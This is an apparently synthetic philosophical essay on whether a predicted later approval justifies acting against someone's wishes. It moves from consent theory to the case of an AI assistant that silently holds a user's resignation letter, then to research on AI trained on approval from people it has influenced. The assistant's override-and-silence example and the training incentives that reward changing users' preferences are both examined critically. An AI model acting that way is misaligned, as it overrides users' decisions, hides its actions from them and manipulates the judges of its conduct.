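# Acting on a forecast that the person will approve afterwards: how the justification works and how it fails

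## What it means to act on a forecast of later approval

People sometimes do something to another person without that person's agreement, or over their refusal, because they expect the person to approve later. Parents do this to children and doctors to patients. AI systems can do it too, and some researchers have proposed training them on a prediction of what the user will eventually approve. An intervention, as the word is used here, is anything one party does to or for a person that changes their situation, body, beliefs or wants, such as treating them, restricting them, advising them or staying silent.

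Take an AI assistant that can send email for its user. At one in the morning, after a bad day at work, the user dictates a resignation letter to her manager and tells the assistant to send it. The assistant predicts that she will be thankful tomorrow if it doesn't. So it leaves the letter in the drafts folder and says nothing until breakfast. The reasoning that would justify this has four steps:

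1. The user has not agreed to the delay, and her instruction amounts to a refusal of it.
2. The assistant predicts that she will approve of the delay tomorrow.
3. The assistant acts on that prediction and holds the letter.
4. Her approval settles the matter: holding the letter was an acceptable way to treat her.

Steps 1 to 3 describe events, but step 4 is a moral claim, and philosophers disagree about it. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, calls the inference Predictive Glad: if I can predict that you will be glad I did it, I may do it to you. An earlier version is Gerald Dworkin's "future-oriented consent", in which a parent acts on a prediction of what the child will come to welcome. Howard says that even if the inference worked, it would show only that the act is a permissible way to treat that one person. Other people may still have complaints of their own. A surprise party may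 delight John and still overshadow the birthday dinner that his husband had planned. Similarly, if the user's manager needed her decision by six in the morning, her thanks at breakfast don't resolve the manager's complaint.

When the assistant acts at one in the morning, she has not yet approved of anything. It has only an endorsement forecast, a prediction that she will later judge the act right. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, points out that people judge such acts in two different ways. If the standard is what she actually thinks afterwards, the assistant learns only the next morning whether it acted rightly. If the standard is reasonable expectation, a well-founded forecast is enough, even if she turns out to disapprove. Chwang takes no side and asks only that the same standard apply to consent given in advance. A developer has to choose, however, because the assistant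 needs a rule it can use when it acts, and only the forecast is available then.

### Is the assistant being paternalistic?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interference with a person against their will on the claim that it will leave them better off or protect them from harm. The entry's fuller analysis requires that the act or omission interfere with the person's liberty or autonomy, that the person not have consented, and that their good be the only reason for it. The user plainly did not consent, and in the story as told, her good is the only reason for holding the letters. If an assistant held letters because its maker feared lawsuits, that would not be paternalism under this analysis.

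It is harder to say whether the assistant interferes with her liberty. The entry has a similar puzzle about a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. The user can still send the letter herself, but she does not know that she needs to, and the entry counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people interact with language models, gives another reason not to rely too heavily on her remaining freedom: keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI has made does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out.

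A milder assistant would follow the soft paternalists, who allow interference only to find out whether a person knows what she is doing and means it. It would ask whether she really wants the letter to go tonight and, if she said yes, send it without needing to predict what she will think tomorrow.

Developers and researchers have taken different positions on how much further an AI should go. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI said it wanted models to follow a chain of command that includes its own published rules and the instructions of developers and users, even where some people would disagree with the result. It gave respect for human autonomy as one reason. Such an assistant would send the letter unless a higher-ranking instruction told it to wait. *Positive Alignment* (2026), on AI that supports human flourishing as well as avoiding harm, leaves open when a system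 may resist what a user says she wants in order to serve her longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes DAWN, an end-to-end system that infers what motivates a user from unstructured interactions and generates actions from those inferences. Its designers worry about paternalism. They note that AI outputs often sound authoritative, which masks the subjective judgments in them, and they suggest letting users edit what the system proposes.

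The letter is invented, but people do regret sending some messages, so regret is a real possibility for an assistant to forecast. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ways in which the AI might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. They found users who sent messages that the AI had drafted and regretted it afterwards, with phrases like "it wasn't me". The finding does not favour holding the letter, however, because those users regretted words that the AI had written, and this user chose her own. Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered when an action taken on her behalf does not fit her values, a description that might fit sending the letter. Holding it might also disempower her, since they warn that an AI risks doing so when it replaces the user's value judgments with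 its own, however good its intentions.

### What the user might mean by approving

Suppose the forecast comes true and she is pleased at breakfast. Her approval could mean several things, and only some of them bear on whether the assistant acted rightly.

| Term | What it is | In the case of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Agreement before the act | On Monday she told the assistant to hold anything she writes after midnight |
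| Subsequent consent | Consent after the act, which some philosophers hold can make the act permissible | "I don't mind that you held it" |
| Later endorsement | The person's judgment, after the intervention, that it was right to carry it out | "You were right to hold it" |
| Gratitude | Thankfulness for the act or for what came of it | "Thank you" |
| Outcome approval | Gladness at how things turned out, without a judgment that the intervention was right | "I'm glad it never went out" |
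| Hypothetical consent | What a person would agree to if someone asked under better conditions | She says nothing; the claim is that, calm and rested, she would have agreed |

Step 4 requires later endorsement, and outcome approval is the attitude most likely to be mistaken for it. Howard illustrates the difference with a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can be happy with the money and still think the parent had no right to bet it. Similarly, if the manager rang at eight to offer the user a promotion, the user would be delighted that the letter was still in the drafts folder, but she might still take away the assistant's access to her email.

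Gratitude and consent can each occur without the other. Chwang takes consenting to something to mean not minding it, in the practical sense of giving up any claim to compensation. You can do that without wanting the thing, as when you go along to a friend's favourite restaurant but would rather have gone to your own. You can also be very glad of something you never consented to. If a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it, you may be glad that things turned out as they did and still be justified in seeking payment for your soaked belongings. So the user's thanks are weak evidence of her consent, even her consent after the fact.

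Chwang thinks consent after the fact can make a moral difference, mainly because the usual objections to it apply equally to consent in advance, which everyone accepts. Brainwashing and rosy thinking, for example, can distort both. Sun (2025) disagrees in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, giving the example of a patient who agrees to surgery to restore the function of his broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, a very good judge of who will like the results, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient wakes up and loves his new nose. Sun holds that the surgeon has seriously wronged him.

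Chwang could reply that loving the nose is gratitude rather than consent. But in Sun's second version, the patient wakes up upset and stops minding after a few years. This meets Chwang's own test for consent, yet it seems odd to say that the surgery became acceptable when the anger wore off. Chwang can still say that a clear refusal at the time sometimes outweighs consent at another time, as he already does about sex. Extending this to surgery is plausible, but each such extension leaves fewer acts that subsequent consent can justify. The exception might also cover the letter, since the user's instruction to send it was clear too.

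Prior consent would strengthen the assistant's position, though even that is open to dispute. Sun discusses a woman who told her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a rope swing if she could not bring herself to jump. On the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her, and she was glad afterwards. Sun argues that her refusal cancelled the earlier permission, so he wronged her even though she was glad afterwards. The argument covers consent to what others do to our bodies, and Sun allows that consent about property can be irrevocable, so the argument probably does not invalidate an order to hold late-night email.

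Hypothetical consent differs from everything else in the table because nobody ever gives it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, starts with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion and a walker about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. It seems to matter that the patient would agree if she were awake, and that the walker would turn back if he knew. An endorsement forecast is about what the person will actually think after the act has had its effects. The two can differ. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's case of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. You would predict that he would consent if asked but would not endorse your taking the book afterwards.

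Enoch thinks that hypothetical consent can show that an act fits a person's deep commitments, but that it cannot replace her own decision where the decision is hers to make. In his example, his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. He understands the health issues and wants the salt anyway. If the choice is his and he has made it, what he would choose under other conditions is irrelevant. The case of the resignation letter seems very similar. The user is awake, and nothing in the story suggests that she misunderstands what a resignation is. The assistant's best argument is that one in the morning after a bad day is a poor time to decide, which is a reason to ask her again.

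### The forecast as a probability

What the assistant has computed is a conditional probability:

P(endorses later | act)

The forecast is the probability that the user will later approve if the assistant holds the letter. Even if that probability is 0.9 and the figure is correct, it leaves out three things.

P(endorses later | no act) is the probability that she would endorse the assistant's conduct if it had sent the letter as she asked. If that is also 0.9, because people often make peace with whatever happened, then the forecast gives no reason to prefer holding the letter to sending it. Howard's example is a choice between working on a paper and seeing an old friend. You will be glad of either, so expecting to be glad of one is no reason to choose it over the other. For Howard, a predicted approval starts to count only when compared with a forecast for the alternative, and the clearest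 case is one where the person would be glad of the act and would regret its omission. If the probability of endorsement after sending were 0.2, the assistant would at least have a comparison that favors holding the letter.

The people who cannot or do not answer are missing as well. An assistant would probably learn its 0.9 from earlier users, and some of those never replied. Say it held letters for 100 people, 60 of them gave a verdict, and 54 of the 60 approved. Approval among those who answered is 90 per cent. Among all 100 it is

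(0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × x)

where x is the unknown rate of approval among the silent 40. If all of them objected, the true figure is 54 per cent, and if all of them approved it is 94 per cent. The records cannot narrow that range without an assumption about why people went silent. A single person can also drop out for good, and critics of subsequent consent have asked what happens if lightning strikes her before she can give it. Chwang answers that it depends on the standard. If reasonable expectation decides, whoever acted on a well-founded forecast is still in the clear. If what actually happens decides, the lightning does defeat the justification, but bad luck can defeat a reliance on prior consent too. Neither answer does anything to fill in x.

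The formula also doesn't specify when the person must approve. The user may still be furious at two in the morning but thankful at nine, and a year later, stuck in the same job, she may wish that the letter had been sent. Chwang discusses this problem and finds no easy rule for which verdict should count most, since there is a case for the calmest or best-informed moment and also for the first moment after the act. He adds, correctly, that people waver before an act too. But a forecaster who can choose the date has extra freedom, because given enough time the person will often approve at some point.

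### How the justification can fail

There are four ways for it to go wrong.

- The forecast is wrong, and at breakfast the user is angry that the letter did not go.
- The act produces the approval, as when the delay and the assistant's explanation of it bring her round to a view she would not otherwise have held, or when she comes to like the job because she has lost the chance to leave it.
- The objectors are missing from the evidence, because the users who most resented the assistant's delays stopped using it and nobody recorded what they thought.
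- She approves of the outcome and not of the act, and the assistant counts the one as the other.

A separate objection is that it was her decision whether to resign that night, and the assistant gave her no say in it. This objection applies even when the forecast is correct and she sincerely endorses the delay.

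## The clown whose father broke his legs: does future gladness justify an act?

In 1962 the journalist A. J. Liebling told a story about one of the last of the Fratellinis, a family of clowns. The old man had explained on Paris television why good young circus clowns had become so hard to find. When he was a child, he said, "my father, bless him, broke my legs", so that he would have a clown's funny walk. He added that some people would now disapprove. Liebling told the story to complain about French labour and schooling laws that stopped restaurants from training young children. He thought the best Paris kitchens had declined as a result.

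Howard uses the story, which she calls supposedly true, to test Predictive Glad, the inference from "you will be glad I did it" to "I may do it to you". She imagines the father reasoning in advance that clowning is the best profession in the world, that he is glad his own father broke his legs, and that his son will one day be glad too. The forecast is correct. The son approves of the leg-breaking itself as well as the career that followed, so this is later endorsement and not mere outcome approval. Howard still thinks the father was obviously not justified, and it is hard to disagree. So something is wrong with the inference even when the forecast is accurate and the endorsement sincere.

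### The parental wager

The idea under test comes from Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972). In a short passage that Chwang quotes, Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later recognise the wisdom of the restrictions. He presents this as a limit on parental power, so parents may not impose anything they can't expect the child to accept eventually. It doesn't follow that they may impose whatever the child will accept. The Fratellini father stayed within the limit, which is a good reason to doubt that staying within it is enough to justify an act.

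Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, noticed that Dworkin had not developed his own suggestion, and she built a theory on it. Her theory sets a condition based on actual consent, which she claimed was both necessary and sufficient for justified paternalism. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes the part about timing. The person may consent explicitly before or after the interference, or she may be disposed afterwards to consent when someone asks her or when she learns a relevant fact. This last clause widens the theory a good deal. A man whom a stranger drags off an unsafe bridge might be furious and still meet the condition, if he would consent on hearing that the bridge was about to collapse.

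Carter called her condition "rather complex", so she might have had a way to exclude the father. But if consent afterwards is sufficient, the condition needs a further clause to exclude him, and most of the later argument is about what that clause could be. According to Chwang, by 2009 philosophers no longer considered the idea viable and mentioned it only while discussing other topics.

### Chwang's replies

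Chwang's general reply, that consent in advance has the same problems, works better against some objections than against others.

The most basic objection is that consenting to the past makes no sense. Van De Veer argued that a person who can give up a right still has it until she does, and he found it very mysterious that consent on Tuesday could remove a right she had on Monday. Chwang replies that if consenting just means not minding, people can clearly do it afterwards. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper in a dissertation and only then asked permission. Chwang had no desire to be cited, but he told the student he didn't mind, so he consented without being grateful. He complains that critics such as Tziporah Kasachkoff attacked a gratitude theory, although Dworkin had never used the word "gratitude". He admits that defenders of the consent theory invited the confusion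 by writing about "welcoming" and "approval".

Another of Kasachkoff's arguments is harder to answer. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, reports her example of stolen property, in which the owner's later approval doesn't turn the theft into a loan. Gunderson connects this with the purpose of rights that require consent. A patient's right to refuse treatment protects her because the doctor needs her agreement before he starts. It would protect her very little if he could start first and find out later whether she agreed. Chwang's comparison with prior consent doesn't remove this difference, because a person who refuses beforehand can expect the other to stop, but afterwards she can only complain.

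Chwang does answer a related worry, that a later event can't give anyone an earlier power. A bank may lend you money today because you will repay it later. But he concedes that if reasonable expectation is the standard, the authority to act comes from the justified forecast and not from the later consent. This is a large concession, because the theory's appeal was that it rested on actual consent.

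The "bilking" objection is that the person may be killed, by lightning for instance, before she can approve. Chwang replies that bad luck can defeat prior consent too, and imagines a patient who refuses surgery and meddlers who tamper with the evidence so that the surgeon honestly believes the patient had agreed. Judged by the facts, the surgeon operated without consent. I think this reply succeeds as far as it goes, but Chwang allows that later consent may in practice be much less certain than prior consent. If so, many forecasts of it will not be good enough to act on.

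He thinks the forecast is good enough in John Stuart Mill's unsafe bridge case, and that later consent explains well why we may seize the walker. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* gives a different account of the same case. If the walker condemns the rescue afterwards, nobody may interfere with him again, but the original interference was still justified if nobody knew he would object. On this account, his impaired decision (he presumably doesn't know about the danger) justifies the rescue, and his later consent isn't needed.

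Kasachkoff also asked what to do about someone who is grateful at first, regrets the intervention later, and may change her mind again after that. Chwang knows of no easy rule for such cases. He imagines a creature that likes wearing its red hat but has five lucid minutes in its whole life, during which it orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. He has no strong intuition about whether to obey, and most readers probably won't either. The problem may be general, since people also waver before an act, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide which of several predicted opinions to rely on.

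### Don Juan, and refusals in general

The hardest case for Chwang is a Don Juan who has sex with women despite their refusal because he justifiably believes that they always change their attitude afterwards. This is rape, whatever the women come to think. Chwang suggests that readers are imagining women who welcome the encounter in retrospect, which would be gratitude, not consent. If a woman merely stopped minding and never welcomed it, he says, Don Juan was arguably permitted to do it. I doubt that many people will accept this, and Chwang doesn't rely on it. He grants that Don Juan acts wrongly and attributes this to special rules for sex. If a woman agreed yesterday and refuses now, a man who goes ahead has raped her, but nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless. By contrast, someone who agrees to sell his Beatles albums and then has second thoughts has a weaker claim to back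 out.

But the rule doesn't seem to apply only to sex. Dougherty, in *Fickle Consent*, describes Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and has asked a friend to pierce his ear. On the morning of the appointment he loses his nerve and calls it off. The friend knows Alfred always does this, and that he will later say the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to pierce his ear. Dougherty also thinks it would be wrong to walk across a neighbour's lawn after she has withdrawn permission because she mistakenly suspects you of stealing her garden gnome, even if you can prove your innocence and know she will relent.

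Dougherty argues that, outside binding contracts, a refusal given now in a suitable state of mind outweighs consent given at any other time. Other considerations can outweigh the refusal, so you may still cross the lawn to escape a violent mob. The sale of the Beatles albums is a contract, so it is a poor counterexample. If Dougherty is right, Chwang's exception for sex extends to nearly every case in which an adult of sound mind says no.

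Sun goes further, and thinks that a refusal counts even when pain and fear have disturbed the person's judgment. Dougherty finds it plausible that a surgeon may, for that reason, carry on when a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic begs him to stop. Sun holds that a person's later attitude can't determine whether someone acted with their consent, and she illustrates this with the patient who comes to love the nose he never agreed to. She also suspects that people tend to forget an act was wrong when its results are good. She doesn't conclude that overriding a refusal is always wrong on balance. If you lie to your spouse to protect a friend, you may do the right thing and still owe your spouse an apology. Similarly, someone who overrides a refusal in an emergency might act rightly without consent, and might have something to apologise for. This seems to me a more accurate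 description of such cases than Chwang's, because it doesn't require the rescued person's later attitude to change what happened earlier.

Subsequent consent is then most likely to justify an act when the act overrides no competent refusal, as with an unconscious patient or a small child. The Fratellini boy was a small child, so none of this settles whether his father was justified.

### Where the approval comes from

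Suppose a mad scientist brainwashes bystanders so that they later consent to whatever he did to them. Chwang first thinks this is only another change of mind, and that the opinion from before the brainwashing counts for more. But he sees that this answer doesn't cover children. A child whose parents raise him in a cult may come to approve of every restriction they placed on him, and he never held an earlier opinion to weigh against his approval. The same is true of a child with a good ordinary upbringing, whose parents restrict him and also give him the values by which he will judge the restrictions.

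Chwang says that the difference must lie in the causal route from the act to the approval. Brainwashing produces consent by skipping the person's rational faculties. Pulling someone off a bridge doesn't, because he can still think about whether he minds. Beyond that Chwang leaves the matter "nebulous", in his own word, and says that consent theorists will have to work it out. (AI systems that are scored by people they have influenced raise the same problem.)

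Intuitions about causal routes are not very stable either. Dougherty discusses a case by Andy Egan in which the Sirens' song leaves Odysseus sane but gives him a calm new preference for staying and listening. Dougherty thinks that sailors who keep him tied to the mast are holding a rational man against his will. But when he polled a philosophy conference by a show of hands, the audience voted 27 to 10 that the sailors were permitted to keep him tied up.

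Carter adapted a case from John Rawls's discussion of paternalism, but Rawls had a stricter view of manufactured approval. Howard takes up Rawls's example of an involuntary conversion, in which a psychiatrist is deciding whether to give a patient a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will replace one of her philosophical beliefs with another. She may later sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment, but for Rawls her endorsement has no bearing on whether the psychiatrist may go ahead. In Howard's explanation, the psychiatrist says the treatment is permissible because the patient will be glad of it. Asked why she will be glad, he can only answer that he will have given her the treatment. That explains what causes her approval but gives no reason to think her approval is correct.

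Howard thinks Rawls rejects the patient's approval too quickly. Approval that the treatment simply implants justifies nothing, but the treatment might lead her, over the years, to values that she holds sincerely and can defend with her own reasons. All our values have causes, including our families, our bodies and the accidents of our lives, and that alone doesn't discredit them. Someone who hated piano lessons as a child, and now loves music because of them, can still be right to be grateful for them.

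I find this convincing about the piano, but it makes the clown's case harder. The old man's approval came from a lifetime of clowning, not from a drug or a shock, and he could explain at length why the art is worth what he suffered for it. Breaking his legs did not bypass his reason either. He passes Chwang's test and seems to pass Howard's, so we can't use the causal route, as they describe it, to explain what his father did wrong.

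### When gladness is good evidence

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, treats the problem as one about evidence. One evening, while deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, she realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day. That looks like an excellent way to decide. By being glad she means preferring what happened, all things considered, to what would have happened otherwise, whatever one's mood. Things will go better if she works, and this fact, rather than her future gladness, makes it right to work. It also explains why she will be glad.

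Suppose a couple's baby, Stevie, is deaf. Doctors offer him a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve so that the user can perceive speech. Implants generally work best if the child gets them before age three, so his parents have to decide for him. They have deaf friends who value their lives and their culture and do not wish their deafness had been treated when they were babies. The parents can see that if they decline, they will love Stevie as the deaf man he becomes and will be glad they declined. Harman thinks they would be mistaken to infer from this that they should decline.

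The inference relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect to prefer it later, provided that the later preference will be reasonable and your knowledge and judgment will be no worse by then. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs, since beliefs aim at the truth, which will be the same tomorrow. Preferences are different because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love. A woman who had a child at fourteen can admit that it would have been far better to wait and still reasonably not wish her child away. At fourteen, before she conceived, she had no child to love, so she didn't have that reason to prefer having one then.

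So for Harman, expecting to be glad is normally a good reason to think you should do something, but certain facts defeat it. Her partial list is:

- The gladness will be unreasonable, as when a drug leaves you happy with choices that are seriously harming you.
- It will rest on misleading evidence, as when an explorer wrongly believes that she has made a great discovery.
- It will come from love for someone, or attachment to them.
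- It will come from your being unable to identify with the person you would otherwise have become.

The last item plausibly applies to the old clown, who probably can't imagine himself as a Fratellini with an ordinary walk. It applies equally to Stevie, whichever way his parents decide. Howard objects that a list like this excludes far too much. Almost anything important that parents do will shape who the child becomes, so his later gladness could guide them only on small matters such as bedtime. She is also asking a different question from Harman, who wants to know what a person should do, all things considered, and usually looks for the best outcome. Howard's question is whether an act is a permissible way to treat someone, and parents may permissibly do many things that are not best for their child.

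They also disagree about whether deafness is worse than hearing. Harman thinks it is, because being deaf limits a person's possibilities in important ways and what deaf culture offers doesn't outweigh the loss. She recognises that this is controversial, but part of her argument doesn't depend on it. Even if deaf adults are reasonably glad that nobody treated them, it doesn't follow that everyone should have preferred no treatment when those adults were babies. She also doesn't think parents should remove every trait that burdens a child. Parents who could change a child's race or sexual orientation in a prejudiced society wouldn't necessarily be right to do so, and she calls it a hard question why deafness is different.

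Howard isn't persuaded that Stevie's life as a whole would go better with the implant. The remaining possibilities aren't necessarily worse because others are closed off, and many of the hardships come from how other people treat deafness. She notes that many Deaf people reject even Harman's word "cure", since an implant does not make anyone hearing. Nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, who can't easily imagine a deaf life, so Howard advises them to rely on testimony from people who have lived one. I don't think predictions of gladness can settle this disagreement. Happy deaf adults show that a deaf life can be very good, which Harman never denied, and happy adults with implants show the same about life with an implant.

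### Comparing the futures

Howard's remedy, in both the father's case and Stevie's mother's, is to compare the forecast for the act with a forecast for the alternative. She reaches it through several versions of the principle.

| Principle | What you must be able to predict before acting | Does it justify breaking the boy's legs? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Glad | He will be glad I did it | Yes |
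| Full Predictive Glad | He will be glad, reasonably and with adequate knowledge of his situation | Yes, if the clown's gladness is reasonable |
| Future Endorsement | He will reasonably endorse my decision, though he can't or doesn't now | Yes, if his endorsement is reasonable |
| Predictive Glad/Conjectured Regret | He will reasonably be glad if I do it, and would reasonably have regretted it if I had not | No, because a son with sound legs would not regret them |

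Some invented numbers show how the last version differs from the others. Say that 90 per cent of sons whose fathers break their legs later endorse it, and 90 per cent of sons whose fathers leave their legs alone endorse that:

P(endorses breaking | father breaks) = 0.9

P(endorses abstaining | father abstains) = 0.9

Because the two forecasts are equal, they favour neither choice, as with the resignation letter. A father who looks only at the first line misses this and concludes that he may break the boy's legs. If the second figure were 0.2, the forecasts would favour breaking them, since most sons would otherwise grow up wishing that their fathers had done it. If both figures were 0.2, approval again couldn't guide the choice, as with Milo in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who wants to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out.

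A real father in this family would also have trouble getting the second number. He has testimony only from clowns, who are more likely than the other men to appear on television. He would also need to hear from men whose fathers left their legs alone, and from any whose legs were broken but who never became clowns.

Harman gives a good counterexample to breaking the tie by asking which choice the person would be *more* glad of. Mary has four children and is barely coping. A fifth would make all of them considerably worse off, but if she had one, she would love it so much that she couldn't bear the thought of its not existing. If she doesn't have one, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent. She would therefore be more glad of the worse choice. Howard also declines to compare how glad the person would be, because the act changes the values by which the person will judge it.

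Harman considered a principle very like Howard's final one and was unsure about it. If love can make it reasonable to be glad of a bad choice, perhaps some kind of aversion could make it reasonable to regret a good one. A person might then correctly predict that she would regret the better option and be glad of the worse, and following the principle would lead her to choose the worse. Harman tried an example about torture but did not find a clear case. She left the question open, so this remains only a possible objection.

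### Does the remedy condemn the father?

Future gladness doesn't by itself justify an act. If the boy would be glad either way, Howard's final principle justifies neither breaking his legs nor leaving them alone. She concedes in a footnote that the principle doesn't suit the clown's case, since the father doesn't expect his son to regret either choice. To get a verdict, she has to discount one of the two approvals.

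She does so because the clown's approval may be an adaptive preference, one he formed by adjusting to limited options. Breaking the boy's legs is meant to narrow what he can become. The father has to admit this however highly he values clowning, so he can't tell in advance whether his son's blessing will be a real judgment or a way of coping. The approval of a son with sound legs isn't open to the same doubt. In the numbers above, suppose that up to 60 of every 90 blessings might be ways of coping. The father can then count on only 30 endorsements in 100 if he breaks the legs, against 90 if he doesn't. The comparison now favours leaving the boy alone, but only because of the discount for coping, and nobody knows how large it should be.

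Howard doesn't apply the discount to Stevie. She argues that his mother can reasonably hold that a deaf child who learns sign language may pursue as wide a range of worthwhile lives as a child with an implant, although some goals will be harder to reach. His gladness would then be reasonable on either path, and his parents would have to decide on other grounds. Howard adds that they could still go wrong. Some Deaf advocates accept that a child with an early implant may grow up reasonably glad of it, but they still think his parents made a mistake. I think the argument about deafness returns here, though. Howard wanted to avoid ranking the two lives, but she can treat the mother differently from the father only if it is reasonable to deny that deafness significantly narrows a child's options, and Harman doesn't deny that it does.

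Even with the discount, Howard concludes only that the son's future attitudes can't justify breaking the boy's legs but can justify leaving them alone. Those attitudes don't show that breaking them was wrong, and the father might in principle have had some other justification. Howard sets the violence aside, and suggests that anyone distracted by it imagine a medical procedure with the same result.

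Most people who hear the story probably react to the violence, and Sun's work on consent gives a reason to take that reaction seriously. She argues that a child too young to make autonomous decisions still feels what others do to his body and should keep some control over it. Adults may sometimes force necessary medical treatment on a child, but breaking his legs to give him a comic walk is not medically necessary. On this view, the father wronged his son when he broke the boy's legs, and the son's approval in old age does not change that.

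## An AI scored by the person it has changed

The clown's father had only one son and had to guess what the boy would think later. Developers who train an AI system on people's approval can let the system try something on many people, collect the scores, and reinforce whatever scored well. If an action changes people so that they come to approve of it, training will reinforce that action too, even if nobody at the company intended this.

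*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any request for unhealthy food that she makes later. But training rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did. A forecast on the first day that she would endorse it would have been correct, but the Alice who asked for help might still have found the result horrifying.

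### A model in which the judge can change

Researchers often describe an AI's decisions with a Markov decision process, a model in which the AI repeatedly takes an action, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with a person whose way of scoring can change. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process, and it has five parts:

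- S is the set of states that the world outside the person can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A single one, θ, covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T is the transition rule. It gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action.
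- R_θ is the person's scoring rule when she is in state θ. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score she gives when the AI takes action a in state s and the world moves to s′.

Because T covers the person as well as the world, an AI can raise its score either by doing something she likes or by changing what she likes. Each version of the person can also score actions the AI takes while she is in another state. For example, she can hate the idea today of the AI feeding her conspiracy theories next year, even if she would enjoy them by then.

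Sometimes one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, and then it matters little which state's scores the developer uses. When there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. The developer then has to decide which version of the person will judge. Three of the options are below. R(t; θ) is the score that the person in state θ gives to step t, and the interaction lasts H steps.

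| Objective | What the AI maximises | Why someone might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum over all steps of R(t; θ_t) | The person living through each moment should judge it |
| Initial reward | The sum over all steps of R(t; θ_0) | An AI that ignores later preferences should have no reason to alter them |
| Final reward | The sum over all steps of R(t; θ_H) | People's judgments generally improve with time, so the last one is best |

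The final-reward objective is very close to Predictive Glad used as a training goal. Everything the AI did along the way counts as good if the person, as they are at the end, scores it highly.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues test the objectives on Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step an AI can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he is or returns him to normal. His scores are:

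| | AI does nothing | AI influences him |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | +10 | −100 |
| Bob once influenced | −100 | +100 |

In a one-step interaction, if the AI does nothing, ordinary Bob judges at the end and gives +10. If the AI influences him, he judges as a conspiracy theorist and gives +100. Final reward therefore favours influencing him. Ordinary Bob's −100 is not part of the calculation, so making it more negative would not change the result.

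Under the real-time objective, Bob's objection does count, but only at the first step, which ordinary Bob scores at −100. The converted Bob scores every later step at +100.

| Number of steps | Total if the AI does nothing | Total if it influences him every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

So influencing Bob scores higher from the third step. A stronger objection would only delay this. If ordinary Bob scored the influence at −10,000, the AI would score higher by leaving him alone over any period of up to 112 steps, but by converting him over any longer period. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with no randomness, two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. If the changed person's long-run average score is higher than the best average available without the change, making the change will score higher under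 the real-time objective over a long enough period.

A defender of real-time reward might say that Bob has misreported his feelings. If he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should grow with the number of years he would spend as one. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and ordinary Bob could lower his again, with no natural stopping point.

Both Bobs are content with how the AI treated them. On Howard's principle the case is a tie, since Bob wouldn't regret being left alone. Final reward breaks the tie by comparing how high the two scores are. Harman's mother of four is a good reason to distrust this step, because she would love a fifth child and still be wrong to have one. Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples shows a worse problem. The unchanged person gives inaction 5 and influence 0, and the changed person gives inaction 25 and influence 20,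 so both prefer inaction. The real-time objective still favours influence at every step but the last, because the changed person gives higher scores. Final reward has the same problem over a single step, where influence earns 20 and inaction earns 5. A high final score can therefore come from someone who would rather the AI had done nothing, and such a score isn't later endorsement.

The AI can also time its influence to choose which version of the person scores it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but dislikes the life once he becomes one. Under final reward, the AI's best policy is to encourage him to write at every step except the last. He is unhappy for nearly the whole period, but the Derek who scores it at the end is the ambitious one, who values the poetry.

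It may still sometimes be right for an AI to change what people want. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers as in Bob's case for a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores the nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she won't feel like it. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that nobody should convert Bob, although some would worry about paternalism in Diana's case too. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule based only on the scores and the transitions cannot treat them differently.

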